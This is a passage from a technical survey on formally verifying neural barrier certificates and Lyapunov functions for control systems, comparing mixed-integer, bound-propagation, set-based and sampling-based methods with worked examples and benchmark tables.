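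Extra neurons add binary variables to a mixed-integer program. A verifier that splits the state space, as dReal does, depends more on the number of state variables, because each one multiplies the number of boxes. Halving every side of the state space four times gives 256 boxes for two variables, about 17 million for six and 4.3 billion for eight. A verifier splits only where it must, but Yang and colleagues still name dimension as the limit of their method.

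### Plants that are not piecewise linear

A mixed-integer program needs a linear or piecewise linear plant. Bound propagation can handle other operations as long as each has a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. For example, sin θ is concave on [0, 1], so the chord 0.841θ is a lower bound and the tangent at the midpoint, 0.041 + 0.878θ, is an upper bound. The largest gap between these lines is 0.077. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and recomputing the lines reduces the largest gap to 0.010 on the left half and 0.023 on the right.

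The McCormick envelope is the standard way to bound a product xy, with two planes below the product and two above. If x and y both range over [0, 1], the lower planes are 0 and x + y − 1, and the upper planes are x and y. At x = y = 0.5, the four planes allow values from 0 to 0.5, whereas the product is 0.25. Halving both sides of the box divides the largest error by four. Because the envelope contains the product everywhere on the box, the check remains sound for the true plant.

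The other option is to train a network to imitate the plant and verify the closed loop with that network. As with polynomial surrogates for controllers, the proof applies to the real plant only if the network's error has a proved bound ε. The verifier accounts for this error by adding a disturbance w of size at most ε to the predicted next state. In the example, B(x⁺) is at most −0.1 and B changes by no more than x does, so the certificate remains valid for any ε up to 0.1.

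Li and colleagues state a general version for a function V that is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w) and ψ(w) never exceeds κ·ρ, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ ρ stays in that region, provided that the trajectory and the disturbance w also stay in their boxes. With V = |x|, ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, this gives the same tolerance of 0.1. Each component of w becomes another input, which adds a dimension to the box that the verifier has to split.

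### Mixed-integer checks inside the training loop

Hongkai Dai and colleagues (2020, 2021) used mixed-integer programs to find counterexamples for training, first for piecewise linear systems and then for neural controllers. Wu and colleagues (2023) also rely on such programs for their discrete-time method, DITL. These methods use Lyapunov functions, which prove that the system converges to a target state. If V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, then B = V − ρ satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition. B is a barrier certificate if the region where V(x) ≤ ρ also contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones.

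Mandal and colleagues apply a similar loop to a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The state consists of two positions and two velocities. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, and each thruster force lies between −1 and 1 newton. Its speed must stay below about 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with its distance from the other spacecraft. The verifier is Marabou, which handles piecewise linear networks and uses the optimisation solver Gurobi as its back end.

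Simulation showed the value of a proof, because several controllers docked in at least 99 percent of 4,000 trials, but one of them obeyed the speed limit in 5 percent of the trials and another in all of them. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so checking whole trajectories would need 50 copies of the controller. Mandal and colleagues also tried K-induction on properties such as a shrinking distance, but kept finding counterexamples close to the axes. Abstracting the state space into grid cells produced cycles that the real system does not have.

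Their certificate is a function V with V ≤ 1 on the initial states and V ≥ 1.00001 on the unsafe ones. From every state with V ≤ 1 outside the docking region, V must fall by at least 10⁻⁷ in each step. So V − 1 acts as a barrier certificate until the spacecraft docks, and the steady fall proves that it does dock. The conditions do not constrain the steps after docking, although their task definition requires safety at all times. The bound on docking time is also very long, since a total fall of 1 could take ten million steps. Margins this small leave little room for rounding errors in the verifier.

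The plant is linear and its equations have an exact solution over one time step, so only the speed limit needs approximation. The limit involves the speed and the distance, both vector lengths of the form √(a² + b²). The largest projection of a vector onto a fixed set of evenly spaced directions is a lower bound on its length, and with eight directions, multiplying that projection by 1.083 gives an upper bound. Both bounds are piecewise linear. Mandal and colleagues use the upper bound for the speed and the lower bound for the distance, which makes the unsafe set slightly too large and keeps the proof sound.

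Training a certificate for this system directly almost always failed. Filtering fixes the value of V by a simple rule in the docking region and in the unsafe set, so the network only has to learn V elsewhere. The unsafe-set condition then holds by construction, but the verifier must check separately that no step from the region V ≤ 1 ends in an unsafe state.

Composing certificates enlarges the certified set of starting states. A first controller and certificate cover a small starting square. The next pair covers a larger square and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region certified by the first pair. At run time, a simple rule switches between the controllers.

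| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 10,835 s | 5 of 5, 5,077 s | – |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 6,890 s | – |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 6,645 s | 5 of 5, 9,421 s |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 6,374 s |
| ±11 m | – | – | 5 of 5, 27,860 s |

The table gives the number of runs that succeeded within 12 hours and their average time, including training. For the composed certificates, it shows the sequence of squares with the lowest average. Those averages somewhat understate the time the method needs, because they count only the fastest of the five runs for each earlier stage, and the ±4 m result builds on a stage that succeeded in only two of five runs. Still, the increase from ±3 m to ±11 m is large, and it came from dividing the problem, with no change to the verifier.

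Mandal and colleagues also designed their controller to be easier to verify than the one in the original benchmark. They replaced the original's tanh neurons with ReLUs, cut each of the two layers from 256 neurons to 20 and removed two nonlinear inputs. They shortened the initial training distance from 150 metres to 5, so the proofs cover the last few metres of an approach.

### Bound propagation after training

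Yang and colleagues run the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. During training, they search for counterexamples with gradient steps on a GPU. This takes far less computation than solving a mixed-integer program but can miss violations. They also penalise large weights, which tightens the verifier's bounds. Soundness depends only on the final verification, as in the loops with SMT solvers. Their neural Lyapunov functions contain absolute values, whose kinks would need special treatment in continuous time.

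Yang and colleagues also changed the condition the verifier has to prove, requiring V to fall and the next state to stay in the box only at points in the box where V(x) < ρ. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it may run along the box's edges. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box and certified the largest region V < ρ that fits inside it. For the two-dimensional system x⁺ = 0.9x with V = x₁² + x₂², the earlier methods certify a disc inside the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1. Yang and colleagues' condition certifies the whole square, which is 27 percent larger.

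To compare verifiers, they ran theirs on networks that Wu and colleagues had trained with DITL:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | DITL (mixed-integer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN spends most of its time starting up. The speed advantage of bound propagation grows with problem size, up to a factor of nine. The last row, for the aircraft, does not compare complete proofs because both checks skipped the same parts of the domain. Yang and colleagues found that DITL's check had skipped them, and did the same to keep the times comparable. They report that the corrected DITL implementation fails on this system, so a coding error had let a theoretically sound method accept an unproved certificate.

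Their own networks took 33 seconds to verify for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. They also certified controllers that observe only part of the state and use a second network to estimate the full state. The estimation error is added to the state, which doubles the number of variables. Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum with only its angle measured, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with a six-ray distance sensor and eight variables in total.

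A pure barrier check would probably take less time than this. Near the target state, V(x) and V(x⁺) are both almost 0, so proving a decrease there takes very tight bounds, and Yang and colleagues adapted the splitting rule to handle this. A barrier certificate only needs B(x⁺) ≤ 0, which usually holds with a wide margin deep inside the region.

Bounds can also be used in training. A linear bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve it directly, a technique called certified training. Li and colleagues' version keeps a list of boxes covering the domain, penalises each box whose bound does not yet prove the condition, and splits those that remain unproven. On the planar quadrotor, the resulting networks were five times faster to verify than networks trained on counterexamples.

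Work from 2025 and 2026 aims to certify larger regions. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives an equation whose solution describes exactly the states from which the system converges without violating its constraints. The method trains a network to approximate that solution, then certifies a region with α,β-CROWN or dReal. Approximation errors shrink the region but do not make the proof unsound. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) also seeks regions that remain valid under uncertainty.

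## Bounding the derivative condition over whole regions in continuous time

Bound propagation gives guaranteed bounds on a network's output, but in continuous time the derivative condition also involves the network's gradient. A verifier therefore bounds three quantities on each region of the state space: the gradient ∇B, the velocity f, and their product, the Lie derivative. The derivative condition holds if the upper bound on the product is negative on every region that might contain a state with B = 0.

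### A small network bounded by hand

In the running example, the closed loop is ẋ = x − 2·tanh(x), the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 2. A neural barrier certificate with two tanh neurons is

B(x) = 1 + tanh(2x − 2) − tanh(2x + 2).

It is below −0.75 on the initial set, above 0.96 on the unsafe set, and zero very close to x = ±1. On the region from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

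1. **Gradient.** The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh². The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its derivative lies between 0.42 and 1. The second neuron's input lies between 3 and 5, where the derivative is almost 0. With the weights 2 and −2, the gradient lies between 0.82 and 2.
2. **Velocity.** The plant term x is at most 1.5 and the controller term 2·tanh(x) is at least 0.92, so f is at most 0.58.
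3. **Product.** The Lie derivative is at most 2 · 0.58, or about 1.15.

This bound is too loose to be useful, since the true Lie derivative never exceeds −0.26 on the region. Most of the error comes from step 2, which combines the plant at x = 1.5 with the controller at x = 0.5. Linear bounds avoid this. On this region they show that f is at most 0.114x − 0.481, which never exceeds −0.31, so the Lie derivative is at most 0.82 · (−0.31), or about −0.25, and the check succeeds. The small remaining error comes from multiplying the gradient at one end of the region by the velocity at the other.

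The Lie derivative with n state variables is a sum of n such products, and their errors add up. In a deeper network the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, so it loses accuracy at every layer.

### Enclosing the zero-level set

A check of the whole domain would reject this certificate, because its Lie derivative is 0 at x = 0 and positive beyond |x| ≈ 1.915. The verifier therefore has to restrict the check to the zero-level set, which it encloses because it has no formula for the set.

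Bounds on B can rule out regions where B has no zero. B is below −0.5 for x between −0.5 and 0.5 and above 0.7 for x between 1.5 and 2, so neither region contains a zero. By symmetry, neither does the region from −2 to −1.5, which leaves only the regions around x = 1 and x = −1.

Linear bounds on B can also shrink the region where the Lie derivative must be bounded, so that cruder bounds on the derivative are enough. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, B differs from 0.0025 + 1.523(x − 1) by at most 0.085, so it can be zero only between x = 0.94 and x = 1.06. On that narrow region, interval arithmetic is accurate enough to prove that the Lie derivative is below −0.6.

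### Symbolic bounds for ReLU networks

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) verify control barrier functions for plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. For such a function B, at every state with B = 0, some admissible input u must make the Lie derivative at most 0. The derivative is linear in u, so if each input has a lower and an upper limit, the derivative reaches its minimum with every input at one of its limits.

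Their method relies on constant bounds on each ReLU neuron's slope, which give constant bounds on ∇B. If one entry of the gradient lies between 1 and 2 and the matching entry of the velocity is h(x), their product is at most 2·ReLU(h(x)) − ReLU(−h(x)). With a linear bound in place of h, this expression is a small ReLU network in x, which an ordinary network verifier can bound. Interval methods would instead replace h by its extreme values.

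The method also adds α·B(x) to the Lie derivative, where α ≥ 0 is a constant, and proves that the sum is at most 0. This is the exponential condition with λ = −α, applied only to the boxes around the boundary.

In one of their examples the plant is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u with |u| ≤ 1, the constant is α = 0.5, and

B = ReLU(√2·x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(√2·x₁ − x₂) − 0.05.

On the box where x₁ and x₂ both range from −0.1 to 0, the first neuron is off and the second is undecided. The gradient's first entry therefore lies between 0 and √2, and its second between −1 and 0. With u = 1 the velocity is (x₂, 1), so neither term of the Lie derivative can be positive, and the bound reduces to 0.5·B(x). This reaches 0.025 at the corner (0, −0.1), so the check is inconclusive, although the second neuron is on at that corner and the true Lie derivative is about −1.14. Splitting the box resolves this, because small boxes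 where B is positive also have the second neuron on throughout.

Splitting boxes does not always help with ReLU networks, because a box that contains a kink keeps the full range of slopes however small it is. The wedge-shaped barrier described earlier, with velocity (1, −1), is valid, but the range of gradients over any box around its tip includes (1, 0.5), so the upper bound is positive.

Finding the boundary boxes is a weaker step. Hu and colleagues lay a grid over the domain and keep each cell whose corners give B different signs. They assume that the cells are small enough for B to be monotone in each variable. Without that assumption, the test can miss part of the boundary. For example, if B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, then B is positive at all four corners of the cell with x₁ from 0.995 to 1.195 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. The unit circle passes through this cell, but the method would not check that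 arc. Bounding B over each cell would prevent this.

The experiments use barrier networks with hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons and a grid of 20 cells per state variable. Both baselines use interval arithmetic, and one of them, BBV, also splits boxes. None of the comparisons involves an SMT solver. The table gives the share of boundary boxes that each method proved for α = 0.5 and ordinary training.

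| System | State variables | Hu and colleagues | BBV | Intervals, no splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 72.9% | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| Point robot | 4 | 40.1% | 35.5% | 26.1% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 38.2% | 31.9% | 27.9% |

Even when the verified share is 73 percent, trajectories may escape through a single unproved box, so the method proves a network only when the share reaches 100 percent. Hu and colleagues reached 100 percent with the Dubins car, a simple vehicle model, by removing the limit on splitting and setting α to 0.1. Those runs took less than six minutes. The new method was faster than BBV for small barrier networks, but BBV was sometimes faster for the largest because its cruder bounds take less time per box.

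In their ablations on the Dubins car with α = 0.5, refining the grid from 10 to 100 cells per variable raised the verified share from 33 to 95 percent without splitting, and from 51 to 96 percent with it. The effect of network size depended on the training method. With ordinary training, the large network (hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons) had a higher verified share than the small one (8 neurons per layer). With adversarial training, which trains on the worst state near each sample, the small network had the higher share, 79 percent compared with 44 percent for the large one.

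### Linear bounds for tanh networks

A tanh neuron has no kinks, so the bounds on its slope tighten as the region shrinks. The slope is a bell-shaped function of the neuron's input z. As z goes from 0 to 1, the slope falls from 1 to 0.42, so constant bounds on it are 0.58 apart. The parallel lines 1 − 0.58z and 1.09 − 0.58z also enclose the slope, and they are only 0.09 apart. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) uses linear bounds of this kind to train Lyapunov functions.

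*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* extends such linear bounds to the whole gradient ∇B. Starting at the last layer, it multiplies the bounds by those of one earlier layer at a time and bounds each product with a McCormick envelope. This gives linear functions of x that bound ∇B from above and below. It also bounds the dynamics linearly, using a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed bound on the remainder, and then bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics with a final McCormick step.

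The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. It tries to prove that the condition holds on each simplex, and then to prove that it is violated there. If both attempts fail, it cuts the simplex's longest edge and tries again.

With the signs used here, the condition is Ḃ ≤ −B, which is the exponential condition with λ = −1. The method checks it throughout the region B ≤ 0, not only on the boundary. This gives a stronger conclusion than a boundary check, because a trajectory that starts with B < 0 never reaches B = 0.

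All the networks in the experiments use tanh. For the benchmarks without a control input, dReal checked identical networks.

| Hidden layers | Control input | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | no | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | no | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | no | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | no | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | yes | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
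| 64, 64 | yes | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

The speed-up is more than 300-fold in the cases where dReal finished, although part of it comes from using a graphics processor, which dReal does not. The result supports the claim that the method scales to larger networks. It is little evidence of how the method scales with the number of state variables, because five of the six systems have two or three and the other, a cart-pole, has four.

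For the cart and pole, the proof applies only while the pole stays within the domain, which limits its angle to 30 degrees. The formula that the method checks does not require B to be positive along the edge of the domain, and the safe set restricts only the cart's position.

The other detail is a lower bound that can be unsound. For a tanh neuron whose input may have either sign, the paper's appendix uses the tangent at the lowest input as the lower bound, but this tangent can rise above tanh. For inputs from −0.1 to 0.5, it reaches 0.494 at the upper end, where tanh is 0.462. The published code may use a different line, but anyone relying on the results should check, since a wrong bound on one neuron can invalidate the whole proof.

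Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the analytical properties of smooth activations such as tanh to obtain tighter gradient bounds in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*. They tested their tool, LightCROWN, on a pendulum, a Dubins car and a planar quadrotor, and report success rates of up to 100 percent.

### Training until the loss is a proof

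The methods above verify a finished network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead compute guaranteed bounds at every training step and use them as the loss. The loss adds three terms, with a small margin ε > 0:

- max(0, ε − l), where l is a lower bound on B over the unsafe set;
- max(0, h), where h is an upper bound on B over the initial set;
- the sum of max(0, hᵢ + ε) over all pieces i of an enclosure of the zero-level set, where hᵢ is an upper bound on the Lie derivative over piece i.

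No term can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. Then B is positive on the whole unsafe set and at most 0 on the whole initial set, and its Lie derivative is negative wherever B = 0. These are the strict barrier conditions, so training can stop with B proved to be a barrier certificate, without a separate verifier.

Rescaling B could empty the belt of samples in the work of Peruffo and colleagues, but it cannot empty the enclosure, which always contains the entire zero-level set.

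The sets are zonotopes, which include boxes as a special case. A zonotope consists of all points c + Gβ, where c is a fixed centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For an activation layer, the method adds columns to G to cover the approximation error. The output keeps the β of the input, so the method can track which inputs can produce which outputs.

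Enclosing the zero-level set takes four steps:

1. Compute the output zonotope of B for a piece of the state space.
2. Discard the piece if the output cannot be 0.
3. Otherwise, keep only the values of β for which it can be 0. This is how the one-dimensional region above shrank to the interval from 0.94 to 1.06.
4. Split what remains and repeat.

On each piece of the region, the method works backwards through the layers to enclose ∇B, encloses f, usually with interval arithmetic, and multiplies the two sets to bound the derivative of B. It repeats this at every training step because changing the weights moves the zero-level set.

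Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran their method ten times on each of 13 benchmarks, and it succeeded every time. The table compares its average time with that of FOSSIL, which alternates training with SMT checks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons in B | Set-based training | FOSSIL (success if below 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | none | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 10 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s |
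| Darboux | 2 | 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) |
| Polynomial | 2 | 8 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 5 + 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Ratschan (four sizes) | 3–9 | none | 0.5–1.1 s | 0.9–1.6 s |
| Peruffo | 4 | none | 0.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Peruffo | 6 | none | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) |
| Peruffo | 8 | none | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) |

FOSSIL was faster on four benchmarks, by a factor of about 190 on Exponential, so the paper's summary that the new method is faster holds only on balance. FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor, but the network and the splitting scheme for set-based training varied by benchmark.

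The column of hidden neurons matters more for the claim that the method scales. The barrier for every system with more than three state variables has no hidden neurons, so it is a linear function plus a constant. Its gradient is the same everywhere and its zero-level set is flat, so neither causes the looseness that makes neural barriers hard to verify.

In the ablation on the four-variable Peruffo system, the linear barrier succeeded in every run and took about a second. A barrier with one hidden layer of eight neurons succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of runs, depending on how finely the method split the zero-level set, and its average time was 47 to 362 seconds. But some systems need a nonlinear barrier. On Exponential, the linear barrier never succeeded, while a network with two hidden layers succeeded in up to 90 percent of runs.

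### Dimension and failed checks

The time for one region grows moderately with the size of the network. The main difficulty is the number of regions, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a grid has 20 cells along each of n state variables, a surface such as the zero-level set passes through roughly 20ⁿ⁻¹ cells, which is 400 for three variables, 3.2 million for six and 1.3 billion for eight. Hu and colleagues first have to search all 20ⁿ cells, and they consider systems with more than ten state variables difficult for this reason.

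Recursive splitting avoids searching the empty parts of the grid, but it still has to cover the surface. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' formula, the complexity of a training step is proportional to the number of pieces in the enclosure, which can grow exponentially with dimension, although they describe the complexity as polynomial. For their benchmarks with six to nine variables, they kept the number of pieces small by splitting along only two dimensions at a time, which was enough for flat zero-level sets.

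Linear bounds reduce the number of regions because they stay accurate on larger ones, but they do not change the exponent. None of these benchmarks includes a neural controller. Linear bound propagation could bound one as part of the dynamics, but the bounds on f would be looser.

If a check fails because the verifier finds a state that provably violates the condition, the certificate is invalid, although the system may still be safe. If the bounds are inconclusive, the certificate may still be valid, and splitting the region further or tightening the bounds may prove it.

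A failure of set-based training is even harder to interpret, because the loss can stay above zero when the system is unsafe, the network is too small or the enclosure is too coarse. On the Lyapunov benchmark, the network with eight hidden neurons failed in all ten runs with the coarsest enclosure and succeeded in all ten with a finer one.

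## What samples and simulations can show

All the checks described so far need a formula for the closed loop, and most of them slow down sharply as the number of state variables grows. Much work in robotics skips these checks. Researchers train a barrier on sampled states, run the controller in simulation or on a robot, and report how often the system stayed safe. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this work.

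### Zero training loss and high safety rates

Even a training loss of exactly zero covers only the sampled states, so Dawson and colleagues describe it as statistical evidence.

One of the paper's examples is a satellite that must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 distance units from a target. Its state has six variables, and the barrier network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The training set contains 100,000 random states. A regular grid with that many points in six dimensions would have fewer than seven points along each axis. As evidence, the paper presents a cross-section of the barrier and one simulated trajectory that stays within both distance limits.

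More simulations support a more precise claim. If 1,000 simulated runs from random starting states all stay safe, the failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a system that failed more often would pass all 1,000 runs less than 5 percent of the time. The claim applies only to starting states drawn the same way, runs of the same length, and the simulator's model of the physics.

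A high safety rate across runs is evidence about the controller, but it does not show that the barrier is valid. In the running example, ẋ = x − 2·tanh(x), the function x² − 3.8 is not a barrier certificate, yet every run from |x| ≤ 0.5 stays safe because the controller is good. Training with an invalid barrier can still improve the controller.

Experiments can also test things that a proof leaves out. In another example from the survey, a barrier that takes Lidar distance measurements as input was trained in a single random environment. The robot then navigated new environments, in simulation and in a laboratory, and avoided an obstacle that someone threw in front of it. So the barrier can work outside its training environment, although a few runs cannot show how often it fails.

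Papers in this area sometimes use "provably" without a proof that covers all states. Dawson and colleagues describe one controller for more than 1,000 agents as provably safe, but also list that work among methods with probabilistic guarantees.

### Grids with a Lipschitz constant

The grid argument that bounds a surrogate's error can also prove a barrier condition from samples. Let c(x) be a quantity that must be at most 0 everywhere, and let L be its Lipschitz constant. If every state x lies within distance r of some sample xᵢ, then c(x) ≤ c(xᵢ) + L·r. So the condition holds everywhere if c(xᵢ) ≤ −L·r at every sample. Dawson and colleagues give this test with r equal to half the grid spacing. That is correct if distance is the largest difference in any one variable. For Euclidean distance in n dimensions, r is √n times as large.

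The discrete-time barrier condition requires B(f(x)) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) ≤ 0, so checking it on a grid needs a margin on both inequalities. Let B and the dynamics f have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, and let r be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The condition holds if B(f(xᵢ)) ≤ −L₁L₂r at every grid point where B(xᵢ) ≤ L₁r. For example, take f(x) = 0.9x and B(x) = |x| − 1, so that L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.9, and let the grid points be the midpoints of equal intervals on |x| ≤ 2. With a spacing of 0.1, r is 0.05. The point closest to failing is x = 1.05, where B(f(x)) = −0.055 is below the required −0.045, so 40 evaluations of f prove the condition. With a spacing of 0.2, the test fails at x = 1.1.

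The method uses f only at the grid points, so it works with unknown dynamics if a simulator supplies the next state. But L₂ must then come from another source, such as the physics of the system. As with surrogates, estimating L₂ from sampled slopes does not give a proof.

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 on [−1, 1]ⁿ has about 20ⁿ points, which is 400 for two variables, 64 million for six and 25.6 billion for eight. An adaptive grid, which refines only where the margin is too small, usually needs fewer points, but in the worst case it needs as many. Alavi and colleagues ran a Lipschitz-based method on a population model. With two state variables, the method used a million samples and took 86 seconds. With three, it used 64 million samples and did not finish within 12 hours.

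### Confidence statements from random samples

Random samples support a weaker claim, but the number needed does not depend on the state dimension or the size of the network. To test a fixed candidate B, N fresh states are drawn independently, for instance uniformly from the domain. The violation probability is the chance that another state drawn in the same way violates a condition. If it exceeds ε, all N states pass with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001 and N = 13,809, this is less than one in a million. If no sample violates the conditions, the violation probability is therefore at most 0.001, with 99.9999 percent confidence.

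The samples must be fresh, because training has already fitted B to the old ones. Scenario optimisation is a theory that allows the same samples to be used for finding B and for the guarantee. For a convex program with d unknowns and one constraint per sample, the violation probability of the solution exceeds ε with probability at most

Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

When d = 1, this is the formula for fresh samples. A quadratic B in two variables has six coefficients, so d = 6, and the same ε and confidence require about 25,400 samples. The theory applies to the exponential condition with a fixed λ because that condition is linear in these coefficients.

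Training a neural network is a non-convex problem. Later theory extends the guarantee to such problems through compression. If training on only a few of the samples would have produced the same B, the rest serve as fresh tests of B. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) cites a scenario theory for non-convex problems, and *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) cites work on the link with compression.

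Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee. It assigns each state a score, such as the largest amount by which the state violates any condition, with negative scores for states that satisfy them all. If 999 fresh states are scored, a new state's score is at most the 990th smallest with a probability of at least 99 percent. If that 990th score is negative, a new state satisfies the conditions with at least that probability.

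The 99 percent is an average over possible sets of 999 states. For about one set in ten, the chance that a new state exceeds the 990th score is above 1.4 percent. A claim about one set needs a larger sample or a stricter threshold.

Extending either guarantee from most states to all of them requires a Lipschitz constant again. Suppose c(x) > 0 at a single state. Then c > −L·r at every state within distance r, so a test for c ≤ −L·r fails on a whole small cube. On [−1, 1]ⁿ with uniform sampling, that cube has a probability of at least (r/2)ⁿ, even in a corner of the domain. Ruling out the violation means bringing ε below this value. For r = 0.05 and the same confidence as before, the numbers are:

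| State variables | Grid points | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 35 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 57 billion |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 91 trillion |

Random sampling thus avoids exponential growth only as long as the claim allows some violations.

When the system is noisy, a guarantee can involve two probabilities, one from the samples and one from the noise. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) study discrete-time systems with unknown dynamics. They replace the infinitely many constraints on the barrier certificate B with finitely many from sampled trajectories, and derive a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe.

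### Why a small violating set matters

Random sampling estimates how often states drawn from the sampling distribution violate the barrier conditions. A low violation rate does not establish safety, because safety depends on the states that trajectories visit, and a trajectory can repeatedly visit a tiny set of violating states.

In one example, a state circles the origin once every 2π time units. Its distance r from the origin shrinks at the rate 0.001r, except in a sector covering 0.1 percent of all angles, where it grows at the rate 10r. Initial states have r ≤ 0.5, unsafe states have r ≥ 2, and the candidate barrier certificate is B = r² − 1. The derivative condition holds on 99.9 percent of the zero-level set.

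Every trajectory that starts away from the origin crosses the sector once per turn. The crossing increases r by 6.5 percent, and the rest of the turn reduces it by 0.6 percent. A trajectory from r = 0.5 therefore reaches the unsafe set after about 25 turns, or 154 time units. From any initial state, r stays below 0.83 for the first 50 time units, so a simulation of that length does not reach the unsafe set. A random sample of 1,000 states on the zero-level set has a 37 percent chance of containing none in the sector.

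With more samples, some would fall in this sector. But a sector ten times thinner with ten times the growth rate has the same effect on trajectories. No positive bound on the violation probability is therefore small enough to prove safety. A bound on how sharply the dynamics can change would exclude such sectors.

Sampling whole trajectories avoids this mismatch. If simulations from 13,809 random starting states are all safe, the chance that a new starting state leads to a failure is at most 0.001, with the same confidence as before. This method needs no barrier, but it covers only the simulated duration. In the example, simulations of duration 50 would still miss every failure.

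Some candidates can be used to prove safety even though they violate the conditions on a small set. If the growth rate in the sector is 0.5r instead of 10r, a crossing raises r by only 0.3 percent, and r shrinks by more than that over the rest of the turn. A trajectory that enters the sector at r = 1 briefly leaves the region r ≤ 1, so the region is not forward invariant. But no trajectory that starts in the region exceeds r = 1.004, so the system is safe.

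This argument depends on how long a trajectory spends in the violating set, how fast B can rise there and how far B falls between visits. The volume of the set alone determines none of these, because a trajectory can move slowly through a small set or travel along a thin one. Almost-Lyapunov theory addresses the corresponding problem for stability. It shows that trajectories still approach a neighbourhood of the target if the function fails to decrease only on a sufficiently small set and the velocity does not vanish away from the target. Dawson and colleagues describe attempts to apply the theory to learned certificates as preliminary.

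They also report a result by Boffi and colleagues that the largest volume on which a trained certificate can fail shrinks to zero as the training set grows. This result covers only systems already known to be stable, and by itself it does not show that a certificate trained on a finite number of samples is valid.

### Systems that preserve order

Structural knowledge about a system can replace dense sampling. The method of Alavi and colleagues requires a monotone system, where larger states and inputs lead to larger next states. It also requires an unsafe set that is closed upwards, meaning that any state larger than an unsafe state is also unsafe. In their road traffic example, the state lists the density of cars on each segment, and the road is unsafe if any segment is too crowded.

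Under these assumptions, the system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, one that never decreases when a state variable rises. The usual safety proof shows that a certificate implies safety. Conversely, if the system is safe, let S contain all reachable states and every state below one of them. Then the function B that equals −1 on S and 1 elsewhere is a monotone certificate.

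- B is monotone, because everything below a state in S is also in S.
- No unsafe state is in S. If it were, some reachable state would lie above it and would be unsafe too.
- If x is in S, some reachable y lies above it. Then f(x) is below f(y), which is reachable, so f(x) is in S.

Monotonicity also reduces the check to two corners per box, when the state space is divided into boxes that each have a lowest corner a and a highest corner b. A box passes the test if B(a) ≤ 0 implies B(f(b)) ≤ 0. Any x in the box with B(x) ≤ 0 has B(a) ≤ 0, because a is below x. If the box passes, then B(f(b)) ≤ 0, and since f(x) is below f(b), B(f(x)) ≤ 0. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets need one corner per box. A box in 13,659 dimensions has 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ corners, but the proof uses only these two and needs no Lipschitz constant.

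The training loss adds up the violations at these corners, so zero loss proves that the certificate is valid if the simulator is exact. Zero loss at random samples would not prove this. If training does not reach zero loss, the method refines the boxes and continues.

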